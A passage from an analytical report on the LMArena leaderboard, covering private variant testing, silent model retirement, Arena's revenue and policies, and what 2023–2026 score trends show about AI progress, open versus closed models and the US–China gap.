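LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses no human votes, so the experiment cannot show that a model would gain on Arena itself. This is a serious limitation because AI judges and Arena's voters often disagree. MMLU is also a weak control because it tests knowledge, so a model could get better at writing helpful answers in every setting without gaining on MMLU. The experiment does show that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts, but how much of that improvement would carry over to other conversations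 is unknown.

### Retired models

Arena stops showing older models so that newer ones can collect votes. Its code listed 47 models as retired in early 2025, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 of the 243 public models as "silently deprecated" because those models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April. The paper's breakdown by licence type suggests that about 38 of the 205 had been officially retired, which would leave about 167 withdrawn without notice.

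Open models were slightly more likely than closed ones to have almost stopped appearing in battles (88% to 89%, compared with 80%). Arena may not have chosen to withdraw all of these models. It gives new models extra battles and counts private variants as new, so heavy private testing leaves fewer battles for older public models.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking when the prompts change. Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of battles on old prompts but in only 20% on new ones. If both stay on the site and face equal numbers of old and new prompts, B wins 55% of the battles and leads by about 35 points. If Arena retires D before the new prompts arrive, the two models have only met on old prompts, and B leads by about 380 points. Other models' scores shift too. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with win rates like these, and retiring one halfway through changed the order of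 the whole ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" used extreme win rates in its simulation of model retirement, and did not measure how far retirement had distorted Arena's actual scores. Arena's prompts have changed, however. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was good at Russian would get little credit for it. Arena's reweighting of battles cannot fully correct this.

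### What Arena has changed

LMArena first promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader rule, under which it labels the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

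The policy Arena published in April 2026 addresses the problem Maverick exposed. A company that wants a score before its model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. If it misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

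These rules do not stop a company from choosing among variants. A version of the policy stored in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, leaves most of the paper's five recommendations unmet:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Unmet: private results go only to the company, which may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Unmet: no stated limit |
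| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and fully open models | Unmet: no such rule |
| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly met: sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Met: a public list since June 2025 |

The policy also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include a private variant. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, said that from July 2025 the company would share every vote behind the public leaderboard, but the 2026 versions say that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data.

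### Who pays Arena

Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025, it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that the service had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the figure for December 2025. Customers pay by usage, so this income could fall quickly if large customers tested less.

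That gives Arena a financial reason to keep large AI companies satisfied, and strict limits on private testing could displease them. Before the paid service existed, Singh and colleagues argued that volunteers were giving free feedback that mainly benefited commercial companies, and that Arena's problems had probably grown out of a series of concessions to large companies. None of this shows that a customer has bought a higher rank.

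In its defence, Arena says that its rules are the same for every company and that anyone can check its work, because it publishes its ranking software and some of its votes. Outsiders can use these to test how Arena turns votes into scores, but not to find out how many variants a company tested before release or how the unpublished ones scored.

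## What the rise in scores shows about progress and national gaps

The highest score on Arena's text leaderboard rose by about 205 points between May 2023 and November 2026. Comparing a 2023 table directly with a recent one gives a larger but misleading figure, because Arena has since changed its scale and methods.

### The top score since 2023

Most of the consistent series of scores below comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of AI. It uses Arena's historical scores as of March 2026, with style control on. The last row comes from IT之家's summary of the ranking for 23–29 November 2026, which appears to use Arena's default view, also with style control.

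| Date | Highest-scoring model | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1322 | |
| February 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 1405 | 47 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1503 | 90 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | about 35 |

A lead of 205 points means that Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to win 76% of its battles against the GPT-4 of 2023.

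GPT-4's score of 1322 must be a later re-estimate, since LMSYS did not introduce style control until August 2024. Visitors to the site in 2023 saw lower numbers. GPT-4 had 1274 points in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), and LMSYS put the same version at 1201 that December, after changing to the Bradley-Terry model. The choice of starting point makes a large difference:

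| Score used for GPT-4 | Apparent rise to 1527 | Implied win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1274 (May 2023 table) | 253 | 81% |
| 1201 (December 2023 table) | 326 | 87% |
| 1322 (re-estimate) | 205 | 76% |

Joining the December 2023 table to the latest one overstates growth by 121 points. Most of the difference between the May 2023 table and the re-estimate comes from a shift of the whole scale. Vicuna-13B, then the best open model, rose along with GPT-4, and the gap between them narrowed only from 191 points to 174.

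When Arena released the history of its leaderboards, it described a much steeper climb, with the average score of the top five models rising from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. That history uses the scores as originally published, so it includes the changes of scale. Part of the rise also came from existing models joining the site rather than from the development of better ones. The first leaderboard ranked only open models. A week later, after GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude had joined, the average of the top five was already 1,152.

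Almost all of the gain since March 2026 came in one step. The top score was 1509 in early August and 1507 in early September. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1509 and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it days later with 1525. Argon has since settled at 1520, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which arrived at the end of October, has stayed between 1526 and 1528.

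Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1503 in March and 1503 ±3 in late November, so there is no sign that the scale itself drifted upward in this period. The March score is slightly uncertain, because another chart in the AI Index puts the reasoning version of Opus 4.6 at about 1510, and the November entry seems to be that version. If 1510 is the right starting point, the top score has risen by 17 points since March instead of 24, and Opus 4.6's score has fallen slightly.

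Other models have also barely moved. Claude Fable 5 went from 1509 in early August to 1504 in late November, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 1485 to 1488. Checking several models helps because one could stay level by coincidence, especially since Arena began counting a new kind of battle in May. Recent models are a better check than an old model with a fixed score, such as Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023 that LMArena held at 1114 points in its 2025 analysis of score changes. Newer models can still rise together relative to Mixtral if voters' tastes change.

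### Whether slower growth means slower progress

While text scores hardly rose, scores rose quickly on Arena's web development ranking, in which users compare websites that the models have built. Scores on the two rankings are not comparable, but a lead within either one corresponds to a win rate on that ranking's tasks.

| | Text | Web development |
|---|---|---|
| Top score, early August 2026 | 1509 | 1705 |
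| Top score, late November 2026 | 1527 | 1822 |
| Rise | 18 | 117 |
| Gap between first and tenth, late November | 26 | 77 |

The November leader in web development would be expected to beat the August leader in 66% of battles, compared with 53% for the text leaders. Score drift does not explain the difference, since in web development Kimi K3 fell from 1676 to 1658 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max rose only from 1668 to 1671.

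Which model comes first also depends on the ranking. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 seventh on text and first in web development. It also came first in Arena's agent ranking, with a "net improvement" of 27.44% against 19.12% for the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5. Arena launched this ranking in June 2026 to measure how well models carry out longer tasks. The ranking uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files a model makes, express disapproval or have to try again. Arena changed the formulas for two of these signals in September and October, so the ranking is of little use for tracking progress.

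Epoch AI, a research group, combines many fixed tests into a Capabilities Index. The top score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Earlier types of model had improved by 6 points a year. Growth in Arena's top score also sped up, from 47 points a year to 90, so the two measures broadly match until March 2026.

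Arena's top score and Epoch AI's index agree less well after March. Between March and the start of September, the record on the index rose from 158.6 to 162.5, which is a little over three months of progress at its usual rate, while Arena's top score rose from 1503 to 1507. The index had slowed too, because no model released in July or August beat the June record of Claude Fable 5. The index therefore gives only modest support to the view that progress continued at full speed while text scores stalled. The web development ranking is stronger evidence, at least for coding.

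One explanation for the stall is that everyday prompts no longer separate strong models. If two models answer 80% of prompts equally well and the better model wins all the others, it wins 60% of battles overall, a lead of 70 points. Further improvement cannot increase that lead unless users ask harder questions. If the answers are equally good on 95% of prompts, the limit is 52.5%, or 17 points, which is about as much as the top score rose between August and November.

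Voters may also fail to recognise the better answer when a question is hard. In early September, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1552, 1552 and 1551 on Arena's ranking for coding prompts, according to IT之家. Epoch AI's index puts Fable 5 about seven points above the other two, or half a year of progress. Voters can see which of two websites works, but they may only read the code when comparing two pieces of it in a chat. Easy coding questions would produce the same tie, so these scores do not show which explanation is right.

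A third possibility is that voters' tastes differ from what tests of ability measure. This explains the order of the models better than it explains the slow growth. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1482 on text, 21 points below the older Opus 4.6, but leads it on Epoch AI's index by 157.7 to 155.0. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that have set records on that index since September 2024. Yet no OpenAI model was in Arena's text top ten in late November, while four were in the web development top ten. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, also found that OpenAI's models did better on standard tests than in human votes.

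Voters' preferences are still related to models' ability. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads Arena's text ranking, also ranked first on a combined index of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It had the best result on four of the nine but did not lead in coding or knowledge work, where Arena's text votes would be least likely to reveal a weakness.

### Open and closed models

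The lead of closed models over open-weight ones shrank almost to nothing in 2024 and then grew again. The first three rows come from Stanford HAI:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Points behind the best closed model | Closed model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B (LMSYS) | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 7 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 49 | 57% |
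| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 44 | 56% |

The near-tie of August 2024 extended beyond Arena's overall ranking. LMSYS (2024) reported that month that Llama 3.1 405B also came third on hard prompts with style control on. Epoch AI's index gives the model 129.0, one point less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

By March 2026 the gap was larger than a 49-point difference in voter preference might suggest. GLM-5, released that February, scores 146.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. The AI Index also understates how far closed models dominated the top of the leaderboard. It counts six closed models in Arena's top ten, but its own scores imply that all ten were closed, because the top 15 models scored between about 1464 and 1510, while GLM-5, the best open-weight model, scored 1454.

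The gap between open and closed models was at most 44 points in November. Souissi reports that Moonshot has made Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 1483, available for download. Kimi K3 scored 1488, so the gap would be 39 points if its weights are also open. Either way, the gap has narrowed slightly since March. Chinese companies now make the leading open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is now nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States.

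### The United States and China

The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026 and by 39 points again in November. That corresponds to winning 56% of battles. In between, the gap narrowed to a third of that size:

| Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1405 | 1400 | 5 |
| March 2026 | 1503 | 1464 | 39 |
| Early August 2026 | 1509 | 1496 | 13 |
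| Early September 2026 | 1507 | 1489 | 18 |
| Late November 2026 | 1527 | 1488 | 39 |

The August figure was probably too small. It depended on the score of Qwen 3.8 Max, which IT之家 listed at 1496 in the model's first week on the leaderboard and which had fallen to 1480 five weeks later. With Kimi K3 as the best Chinese model, the August gap would have been 24 points. The gap widened in the autumn because Google's new models scored higher while the best Chinese score did not change. A single release can change such comparisons quickly. Meta's best score rose from 1335 in March, when Stanford HAI described its performance as having flattened, to 1512 in November.

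Stanford HAI expresses the March gap as 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by the Chinese model's score of 1464, and concludes that the difference in performance between the two countries has "effectively closed". The percentage has no useful meaning, because the level of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the gap would become 39 out of 464, or 8.4%. In November the same 39 points amounted to 2.6%, only because both scores had risen. The AI Index gives the 49-point gap between open and closed models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divides once by the higher score and once by the lower.

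The percentage is meaningless, but the conclusion could still be right. It is fair for everyday questions, since few people would notice the difference between two models if one won 56 out of 100 battles against the other. But the lead is real. The uncertainty in the November gap is only about ±11 points, and no Chinese model had yet matched the text score of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than nine months earlier.

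The gap between American and Chinese models was wider on harder tasks. In web development, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth in late November, 70 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which implies that the American model would win 60% of their matchups. This lead was new, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 had been first on the same ranking in July, according to IT之家, and was only 29 points behind in early August. On the agent ranking, Qwen4 Max was again the best Chinese model in November, but it was in 18th place, with a net improvement of 7.30% compared with 27.44% for Fable 5.2.

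Epoch AI's index contradicts the AI Index most clearly for March 2026. The best American model then scored 158.6 and the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the usual rate on Epoch AI's index. The data does not include Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the Chinese model with the highest Arena score at the time, so the true gap may have been smaller. In July, Kimi K3 reduced the measured gap to about five points, or a little over four months.

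Chinese models do not always do better in Arena's text votes than on other tests, though. Kimi K3 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index, by 157.3 to 155.0, but 15 points behind it in Arena's text votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored far below Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's combined index in early November, by 46 to 60. But on AA-Briefcase, the company's test of longer knowledge work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 and Gemini 4 Carbon 1609.
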